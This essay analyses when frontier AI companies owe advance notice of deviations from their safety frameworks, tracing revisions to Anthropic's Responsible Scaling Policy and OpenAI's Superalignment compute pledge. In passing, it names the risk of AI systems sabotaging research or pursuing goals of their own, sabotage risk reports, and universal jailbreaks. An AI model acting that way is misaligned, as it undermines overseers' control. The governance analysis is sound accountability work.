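# Duties to Disclose Anticipated Deviations from Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

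## Safety frameworks and the ways a company can deviate from them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models states how it will assess and limit severe risks from the most capable ones. For example, a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon or automate attacks on critical infrastructure. Such frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They contain commitments, which are statements that the company will do a specified thing, often under a stated condition. A company may later fall short of a commitment or rewrite it, and people inside the company may expect this months ahead. There is no settled answer in AI governance to whether the company should then warn anyone, whom it should warn, or how an outsider could check.

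### Thresholds, safeguards and the if-then form

Most frameworks are built around a conditional commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has capability X, then "risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer will delay its work if it needs time to put them there. The "if" part is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and the "then" part sets out safeguards, or measures that reduce the risk.

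The Carnegie text gives one example, in which the threshold is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

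Nobody can test conclusively whether a model has crossed such a threshold, because that would involve making the weapon. Developers instead use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials or written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier version probably can't do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Some frameworks therefore include a buffer, requiring safeguards once test results indicate that a model is near the threshold.

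The if-then form also pushes companies to forecast. A company that expects a dangerous capability in two years has to work out now what its security staff must finish by then. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, Anthropic said it had to "greatly ramp up hiring" in several teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. Sometimes a company learns from such a forecast that it will probably miss its own standard.

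### From a 2023 proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Its proposal already included a notice provision for a cautious developer that might continue past its own limits because less careful rivals were pressing ahead. The developer should be explicit "with employees, with their board, and with state authorities" that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe.

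Anthropic published the first framework the same month. Most others came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records later additions, and the total reached twenty. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, set thresholds at which risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

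Two of the Seoul clauses are relevant to advance warning. The first commits companies, whose approaches "may evolve", to explaining any changes and their reasons "through public updates". Under the second, they should share details they cannot publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. Neither clause sets a deadline, so a company satisfies the wording whether it explains a change three months before making it or the day after.

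METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. All twelve frameworks include provisions for updating them, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

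### Breach, revision and reinterpretation

A deviation is any gap between what a company does and what its published framework said before the gap arose. How a deviation comes about affects what outsiders can see. Suppose a framework contains the clause "We will complete an outside security test before releasing any model above the threshold."

- Breach: the company releases the model on Monday and the testers arrive on Thursday, with the clause still in force.
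- Revision: on the Friday before release, the company changes "before releasing" to "within ninety days of releasing".
- Reinterpretation: the company leaves the clause alone and decides that a "preview" for forty thousand paying customers is not a release.

Whether a company revises its framework, breaches it or reinterprets it, customers are using a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The three kinds of deviation differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Anyone can detect a revision by comparing the two versions of the document, provided someone kept the old one. Outsiders can detect a breach only if they can observe the company's conduct, and they mostly cannot observe its internal security work. A reinterpretation may leave no evidence unless the company explains how it reads the framework.

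Vague drafting makes this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what the companies wrote, not what they do. But the paper also found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, and concluded that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment. A company can always reinterpret a clause that nobody can clearly break. OpenAI did roughly this in February 2026, when it defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework's wording "ambiguous", according to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

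Companies commonly revise their frameworks, often for good reason. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Frameworks deal with capabilities that do not exist yet, so a company that never amended its framework would soon be following bad rules. But without a change log and stated reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or retreating from its commitments, a problem Stelling and colleagues also raise.

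### From first doubt to public knowledge

Someone in the company can usually foresee a deviation. Typically, an engineer would first doubt that the company will meet a deadline, then a team would forecast that it will miss it, executives would decide how to respond, the company would revise the framework or violate it, and outsiders would find out. In a hypothetical example, a company's framework requires a named security standard to be in place before the company launches any model above its biological-weapons threshold. The company plans to launch its next model on 1 September 2027.

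| Date (2027) | Event | Days to launch | Notice the company could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An engineer learns that key hardware will arrive late and doubts that the standard will be ready | 182 | Internal: to a manager or the officer in charge of the framework |
| 14 April | The security team puts the chance of missing the date at 70%; the testing team puts the chance that the model crosses the threshold at 60% | 140 | To the board; in confidence to a regulator or outside reviewer |
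| 20 May | Tests place the model above the threshold; executives keep the launch date and decide to amend the clause | 104 | To all of these, and to the public |
| 27 August | The company posts a new text: the standard is now due "within 120 days of launch" | 5 | Public, but of a change already made |
| 1 September | The model launches without the standard in place | 0 | None in advance |
| 15 September | A researcher compares the two versions and writes about it | – | Explanation after the fact |

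As of April in the table, a deviation requires both that the model cross the threshold and that the security work run late. If the two are independent and launch plans don't change, the chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Each team has only its own forecast, so someone has to combine them to get this figure. By 20 May, tests have shown that the model crosses the threshold, so the chance of a deviation rises to 70%. Then the executives decide to amend the clause. From that afternoon, the company has a plan as well as a forecast, and it can report the plan truthfully without predicting anything.

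The executives had other choices. If they had launched without changing the clause, the company would have breached it on 1 September. If they had decided that "in place" means "under installation", nothing would have appeared on the website in August and the researcher would have had no versions to compare. They could also have delayed the launch, which would have prevented the deviation they anticipated and left nothing to disclose.

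### Why warn early, and why that is hard

The basic reason for advance notice is that other people can still act on it. In April the board can move the launch or pay for faster delivery, a regulator can ask what will protect the weights in the meantime, and an outside reviewer has time to examine the substitute measures. A customer who chose the company for its security can wait before signing. By 27 August almost none of this is practical. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, also addresses timing. Its list of information to share includes the security steps a company has taken and how many weeks or months its evaluators will have.

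The objection to this is that a doubt may prove unfounded. Suppose the security team records forty doubts about deadlines in a year and four of them end in a missed date. A rule that made every doubt public would produce thirty-six false warnings and four true ones. Readers would learn to ignore the warnings, and engineers might learn not to write doubts down. A rule that required disclosure only once a miss was certain would produce no false warnings, but in the example it would leave outsiders only five days. A workable duty needs a trigger between the two, meaning a fact or a degree of belief that makes disclosure due. The trigger can differ by audience, since an engineer's hunch is reason enough to talk to the officer in charge of the framework but not to issue a press release.

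A company can also remain uncertain for a long time about whether it has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that a risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position may not know whether the condition that triggers its commitment has been met, let alone whether it is about to break that commitment.

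### Where a duty could come from

One source of obligation is ordinary ethics, because the company made a promise and others relied on it. Philosophers disagree about why promises are binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out T. M. Scanlon's account, on which someone who deliberately assures another person that he will do something, knowing that the person wants the assurance, must do it unless that person releases him or some special justification applies. On this account, breaking the promise wrongs the other person even if they lose nothing. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promised act, and on her account breaking it wrongs the other person only if they suffer an actual loss. Employees who joined a company because of its framework, or legislators who held back from legislating because of it, would have a complaint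 on either account.

It is less clear that a framework is a promise. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had broken promises on which people relied. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he had always seen the policy as a first version and wanted readers to judge changes on their merits. On Scanlon's theory, as the Pomona College lecture notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explain, someone who has merely led others to expect an act can discharge the obligation by warning them or compensating their losses, whereas someone who has promised must perform. If Karnofsky is right about what frameworks are, a company owes little more than a timely warning. If Mowshowitz is right, a warning does not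 excuse the breach, and the public has no obvious way to give consent. Mowshowitz still thought it better to announce the change early than to break the policy silently later or edit it just before a release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. The case for notice therefore holds whether or not frameworks are promises, but the case for strict performance depends on their being promises.

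A company's own published commitments are a second, narrower source of disclosure duties. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to publishing changes before they took effect and to logging them. Microsoft committed to publishing updates, "where appropriate", when it adopted them. Google DeepMind said it would revisit its framework early if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been materially undermined". None of the twelve update clauses that METR collected requires a company to disclose that it expects to miss a commitment. Anthropic's came closest, but the company could satisfy it by publishing a change an hour before it took effect. These commitments are also weak because a company can revise the notice clause along with the rest of its policy.

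Law is the third source, and the only one that carries penalties. What the law covers depends on its wording. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to reassess their frameworks when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their adherence "has been or will be" materially undermined. Google DeepMind's clause is similar but lacks the words "or will be".

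## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, with dated notes on what each one changed. Several employees have publicly described how the largest revision came about. It is therefore often possible to compare when people inside the company could foresee a deviation with when the public learned of it.

### The promises of September 2023

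Version 1.0 of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped models and the safeguards they needed into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the systems of the time. ASL-3, the next level of risk, called for stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model weights. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level.

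The same text contained smaller promises that caused trouble sooner. Anthropic would test its models at least every three months, and it would design the tests so that a model judged safe would still be a sixfold increase in scale away from the dangerous capability. It also promised to define each safety level in advance. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes the commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on".

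These restrictions had a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen them in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### October 2024: four shortfalls and looser rules on the same day

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0. In the accompanying note it admitted that it had not met "the full letter" of the old one, and Anthropic listed four instances:

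- The most recent evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval ended.
- The testers had swapped the autonomy tasks named in the policy for others, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out everything a model can do, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
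- The evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Version 2.0 changed the rules behind most of these deviations. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company doubled the testing interval to six months, stopped relying on tests specified in advance, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. Under the new interval, the late evaluations would have been almost three months early. Anthropic also said that it was now tracking the gaps in elicitation.

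Staff must have known about most of this before October. Anthropic explained that the three-day delay let its teams refine their elicitation, which suggests that someone chose to miss the deadline. Someone also chose the new autonomy tasks. Staff had already noted the missing techniques in an internal Capability Report, the company's record of its test results. The buffer required confident predictions that Anthropic's methods could not produce, and the people designing the tests would have discovered this as soon as they tried to make them.

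No outsider could have detected these shortfalls, so Anthropic deserves credit for listing them. It judged that they posed minimal risk, which seems right for the three-day delay, and announcing that delay in advance would have helped nobody. But the buffer was meant to guarantee time to react before a model became dangerous, and Anthropic had found that it did not know how to measure that time. Other companies and governments were drafting similar rules during 2024 and could have used this information. They received it only with the new rule, when it was too late to argue about what should replace the old one.

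In the October note, Anthropic also described the safeguards it planned for ASL-3, while stating that the descriptions were non-binding. The security measures included a structured insider threat program, compartments that would limit what any one employee could access, and a rule requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights.

A footnote in version 2.0 also widened the exception. Williams and Freund report that it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act.

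### March 2025: the promise to define the next level

Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025. On its update page, Anthropic described a new general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, but did not mention that this replaced an earlier commitment. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic recorded that it was dropping the earlier commitment, which was to define the evaluations for each level before its models reached the level below. Its reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so tying them to numbered levels added needless complexity.

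Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise about ASL-4 is respectable, but the timing invites suspicion. When it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 protection. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, published that May, the company acknowledged at the launch a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need it. Anthropic could therefore have foreseen that the promise would soon fall due. It dropped the promise a few weeks after the launch and, 52 days after that, released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

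Lovely noticed on the day of the release. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had already changed what the levels meant. After publication, the company added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level. The changelog supports him at least on the date, because it places the decision to stop maintaining the commitment in March 2025, which means the October 2024 revision had not already ended it.

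Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. If the old clause had still been in force, the company could also have argued that it had not "reached" ASL-3 and so did not yet have to define ASL-4. That reinterpretation would have been harder to spot than the revision Anthropic actually made.

The public could have learned of the full change on the day it took effect, but only by opening the policy document or the marked-up comparison, because the summary on the website covered only the addition. A rule that requires a company to publish its changes does little if the company can leave part of a change out of its summary.

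### May 2025: insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Six weeks later, Anthropic amended a footnote on the ASL-3 Security Standard, which defines the attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing model weights. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision on its update page.

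AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to withstand theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". He doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew what fraction of the staff had such access. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections on 22 May, eight days after the amendment, and Greenblatt wrote the next day that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work.

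Anthropic gave a substantive reason in the changelog. ASL-3 addresses the danger that a model will help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. That danger becomes large when many users have access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. Theft by one of the few employees capable of it adds little to the danger. For the automated AI research threshold, the worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on stolen weights. This reasoning may be sound, but it does not explain why Anthropic presented it eight days before the standard became binding.

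Karnofsky later described confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 security was for. Some staff believed the aim was to prevent even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard had never been meant to cover sophisticated insiders. He thought the company probably met this lower standard even without some of the controls it had worked hardest on. His account suggests that the amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the reading that Anthropic could satisfy.

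Neither the changelog nor the update page records when anyone concluded that the stricter reading could not be met. But Anthropic had been preparing for some time. It explained in its report on the activation that it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before they might be required, and to start refining them early. A security team that had prepared for months would usually know well before the last two weeks whether it could stop its own engineers.

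The public formally had eight days' notice, since the amended text was online on 14 May and Opus 4 launched on 22 May. But Anthropic had not yet announced the model or its ASL-3 protection, so few readers could tell that the footnote would soon matter. To give useful notice, Anthropic would have had to say that it expected to activate the standard within days and was narrowing it first. Readers of the October 2024 plans, which included an insider threat program, would have expected the opposite of a narrowing.

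### 10 February 2026: a warning about a threshold

In the next episode, Anthropic came closest to announcing a problem in advance. Its policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

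On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had made the same observation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document published with that model in late 2025. In February it also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, having promised at the Opus 4.5 launch to write one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

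Anthropic (2025) had already produced a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 the previous summer, with the kind of evidence it expected to need once a model crossed the threshold. It finalised the pilot in October 2025, with a review by METR attached, and noted that its policy did not yet depend on the result.

The February statement counts as advance notice in several respects. Anthropic publicly disclosed an unwelcome uncertainty before any deadline forced it to, and explained why its own assessment was weak. It also responded sensibly, by doing roughly what the clause would require before it was sure the clause applied. A company that always did this would rarely need to warn anyone of a breach.

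But the advance notice at issue here is notice of an anticipated deviation. Anthropic disclosed that a condition might soon be met and that it intended to act as though it already had been. It did not warn that it would fail to do something it had promised. A reader of the statement would have expected the affirmative case to remain an obligation and to come due soon.

Fourteen days later, as Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and with it the commitment to write an affirmative case. By then, staff had been reading drafts of something close to version 3.0 for months. Perhaps the board had not yet approved it, and a company cannot announce a decision it has not made. Still, the February statement described in detail how Anthropic was approaching the requirement without mentioning that the company was considering whether to abolish it.

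### 24 February 2026: version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 contains no such commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a binary trigger, under which the company would have stopped training at a particular threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

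Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed most of the quick biological tests but this did not establish how high the risk was. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was political, as governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which states that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

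Anthropic openly considered the alternative of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5, which were still largely undefined, in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That was to its credit, because lenient definitions would have attracted far less attention than deleting a promise.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved security roughly strong enough to stop state attackers into the industry recommendations. It kept a commitment to delay only in special cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no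 competitor will soon build a comparably capable model. Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The promises it withdrew were about safeguards it had yet to build.

How long Anthropic had been preparing the change is important evidence on the question of notice. Karnofsky said he had been pushing for it for about a year, since February 2025, and took significant responsibility for it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote in an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz that staff had wide access to early discussion of such a regime in January 2025. Thomas added that drafts pretty similar to the final text had been even more visible for at least three months. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently".

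| Date | Event | Could the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic staff can read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 | No |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins to push for the change | No |
| 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Anthropic publishes versions 2.1 and 2.2 and keeps the pause commitment | Yes |
| By about the end of 2025 | Many staff can read drafts close to the final text | No |
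| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its statement on the AI R&D-4 threshold | Yes |
| Shortly before 24 February 2026 | The board approves version 3.0 | No |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0, effective the same day | Yes |

Karnofsky also said that the leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protection in that time without pausing development or coming close to it, and he did not think Anthropic should pause alone. This is a clear case of an anticipated deviation, because at least one senior person expected that the company would probably be unable to do what it had promised and thought it should carry on anyway.

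Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without advance notice, publishing the new text on the day it took effect. The withdrawal did give the public notice before Anthropic did anything the promise forbade, because by its own assessment the company had not yet crossed a threshold that would have required a pause. Karnofsky defended this timing against people who wanted the company to wait. He argued that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other developers, and that the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding could have halted development, but he did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

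If that pressure was real, it is a reason to revise early, and it also shows a drawback of keeping quiet during 2025. Outsiders read Anthropic's threshold findings that year without knowing that a leader of the policy work considered the incentives behind them unhealthy. When Lovely suggested in May 2025 that the company could walk back its commitments at will, a spokesperson disagreed and pointed to the formal process, in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to hold it to account. The answer was accurate, but discussion of removing the central commitment had begun at least three months earlier.

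It is hard to say when Anthropic should have disclosed the coming change. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that its commitments were not firm. Thomas replied that there had been no such moment, only a bundle of intentions, something like case law, and drafts that took ages to finish. Most organisations probably change their minds this way. A duty to disclose triggered by the board's decision would have given the public a few days' warning. A duty triggered by the first serious argument for a change would have given a year's warning, but it would also have exposed every proposal that colleagues later defeated. The circulation of a near-final draft has a clear date, and a duty triggered by it would have given about three months' warning.

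### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people relied on, and part of his evidence is what its employees used to say. He quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the lines were and had never claimed they would not move. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast.

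Habryka thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he also thinks that people who break promises should answer for it even when breaking them is the correct decision. Thomas conceded that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by staff, had made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be, and he included himself among those who had shown poor judgement.

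Another Anthropic employee rejected the charge, arguing that updating a policy and violating it "are completely different actions". He said violations of version 3.0 would include putting knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report or retaliating against someone who reported non-compliance. A critic answered that most people had understood the promise as "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". On that understanding, Anthropic had also implicitly committed to not changing the promise.

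The employee is right that a revision is not a breach. If every loosening counted as a violation, no company could fix a bad rule. The 2023 policy always allowed for amendment, and from 2024 it also contained a fairly broad exception. But the distinction between revision and breach is little help to anyone who relied on the old text. Williams and Freund found that many people had taken the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. If a company sees such a misunderstanding, benefits from it in hiring and reputation, and privately expects to revise the clause, it has a reason to say so whether or not the revision will break any rule. A disclosure duty would therefore have had to cover planned revisions, not just violations, to apply to the most important change in the policy's history.

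The change may also make later warnings harder to trigger. In comments to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. When a sharp threshold has a fixed consequence, everyone can see when a company is in difficulty. If the company instead weighs risks against benefits in a report every few months, it may never reach a particular day when it fails to do what it said.

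### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of the edits were small, but the company revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research more than once. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean several things, and version 3.1 defined it as a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, added that the threshold would not be crossed if the overall rate of progress stayed level, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wrote these reinterpretations into the text, where anyone could see and dispute them, which is much better than reinterpreting the threshold privately.

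Under version 3.4, Anthropic may treat the threshold as crossed when the company observes or expects the doubling, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. A forecast can therefore trigger obligations, which is unusual in a safety framework.

No equivalent exists for the company's own performance. The table sorts the main reporting duties in version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy by whether they concern the future or the past.

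| Duty | Timing | Who is told | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a changed policy and log the differences | On or before the effective date | The public | Forward, but possibly by zero days |
| Set goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap | When the company adopts them | Staff, board and Trust in full; the public with redactions | Forward |
| Outline plans for monitoring and reducing risks | In each Risk Report, every three to six months | The public, with redactions | Forward |
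| Brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust on plans and developments | "Regularly" | The Trust | Both |
| Report noteworthy departures from the safeguards last described | Generally in a later Risk Report | The public, with redactions | Back |
| Report changed or missed Roadmap goals | In a later Risk Report | The public, with redactions | Back |
| Analyse a significantly more capable model used only inside the company | Within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks | The public | Back |
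| Commission an outside check on procedural compliance | About once a year | The reviewer | Back |

The publication rule has become slightly weaker. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, and it now promises to do so "prior to or on" the effective date. The practical difference is small, since the old wording allowed Anthropic to publish a change as little as an hour before it took effect, but the company no longer commits to telling the public first.

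When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk, but this expectation does not apply to temporary changes. A departure that would once have breached the policy is therefore now permitted, but Anthropic must report it afterwards.

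A Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date, which since version 3.4 may fall up to 30 days before publication. If the coverage date is 1 March and Anthropic switches off a safeguard on 2 March, the report it publishes on 31 March need not mention this. The next report may not appear until 30 September, 212 days after the safeguard was switched off. Version 3.0 had no such allowance, so a report published on 31 March had to cover the models deployed on that day. Anthropic made the change so that its reports could be more thorough, which is a fair reason, but it also adds up to a month to the longest possible delay in reporting a deviation.

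Having to report a change afterwards can influence the decision to make it. Karnofsky, describing Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, said that colleagues weighing a change would often remark that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk while leaving people free to make them. The effect depends on readers noticing the change and on Anthropic counting it as noteworthy, which Anthropic judges for itself. Anthropic also sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and Williams and Freund conclude that it will "effectively be grading its own homework", apart from the narrow cases in which the policy requires external review.

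The Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to an early-warning system. It lists concrete aims in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct. Anthropic calls these public goals that it will openly grade, rather than hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to replace much of the pressure that once came from the threat of a pause. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will be as strong an incentive.

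On 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic gave its first grades and reported that it had met two goals. It had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. A company loses nothing by announcing success early, so these announcements are little evidence of how Anthropic would handle a failure. If the security team concluded in June that it would miss a goal set for September, version 3.4 would let Anthropic wait until after September and report the miss in its next Risk Report.

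## Missed promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Anthropic usually disclosed its own deviations, even if late. In three other cases from the same years, outsiders reported a missed promise before the company did. OpenAI had promised computing power for safety research, Google had promised to report on its safety tests, and xAI had promised a finished safety framework. Only xAI had set a clear date, which made its missed promise much easier to prove.

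### OpenAI's computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. Compute means processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips.

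The pledge was for a fixed quantity of compute, based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It set no interim schedule. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and so had pledged to use 20 by July 2027. At an even pace, it would have used a little over four by late May 2024. If it had planned to use one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, it would have used less than one by then and could still have kept the pledge.

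*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported on 21 May 2024, 321 days after the announcement, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Its six anonymous sources were familiar with the team's work, and some feared losing equity under OpenAI's exit agreements. They said that the team's compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far below 20%, and that senior executives routinely turned down the team's "flex" requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. One source said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%, or whether the compute would come evenly over time or mostly in the final year.

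By then the team no longer existed. Its two leaders had left that month, and OpenAI had reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was spending on safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied on 31 July, 71 days after Kahn's report, that it continued to uphold the promise and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than in one team.

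This reinterpreted the pledge in a way that the original text only partly supports. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no claim to the whole 20%. But the pledge was for "superintelligence alignment", and the same announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20%, it has changed what it promised. The reply also did little to correct a common misunderstanding about the size of the pledge, which covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources without that limit, and NDTV described the promise in the same way when it reported the answer.

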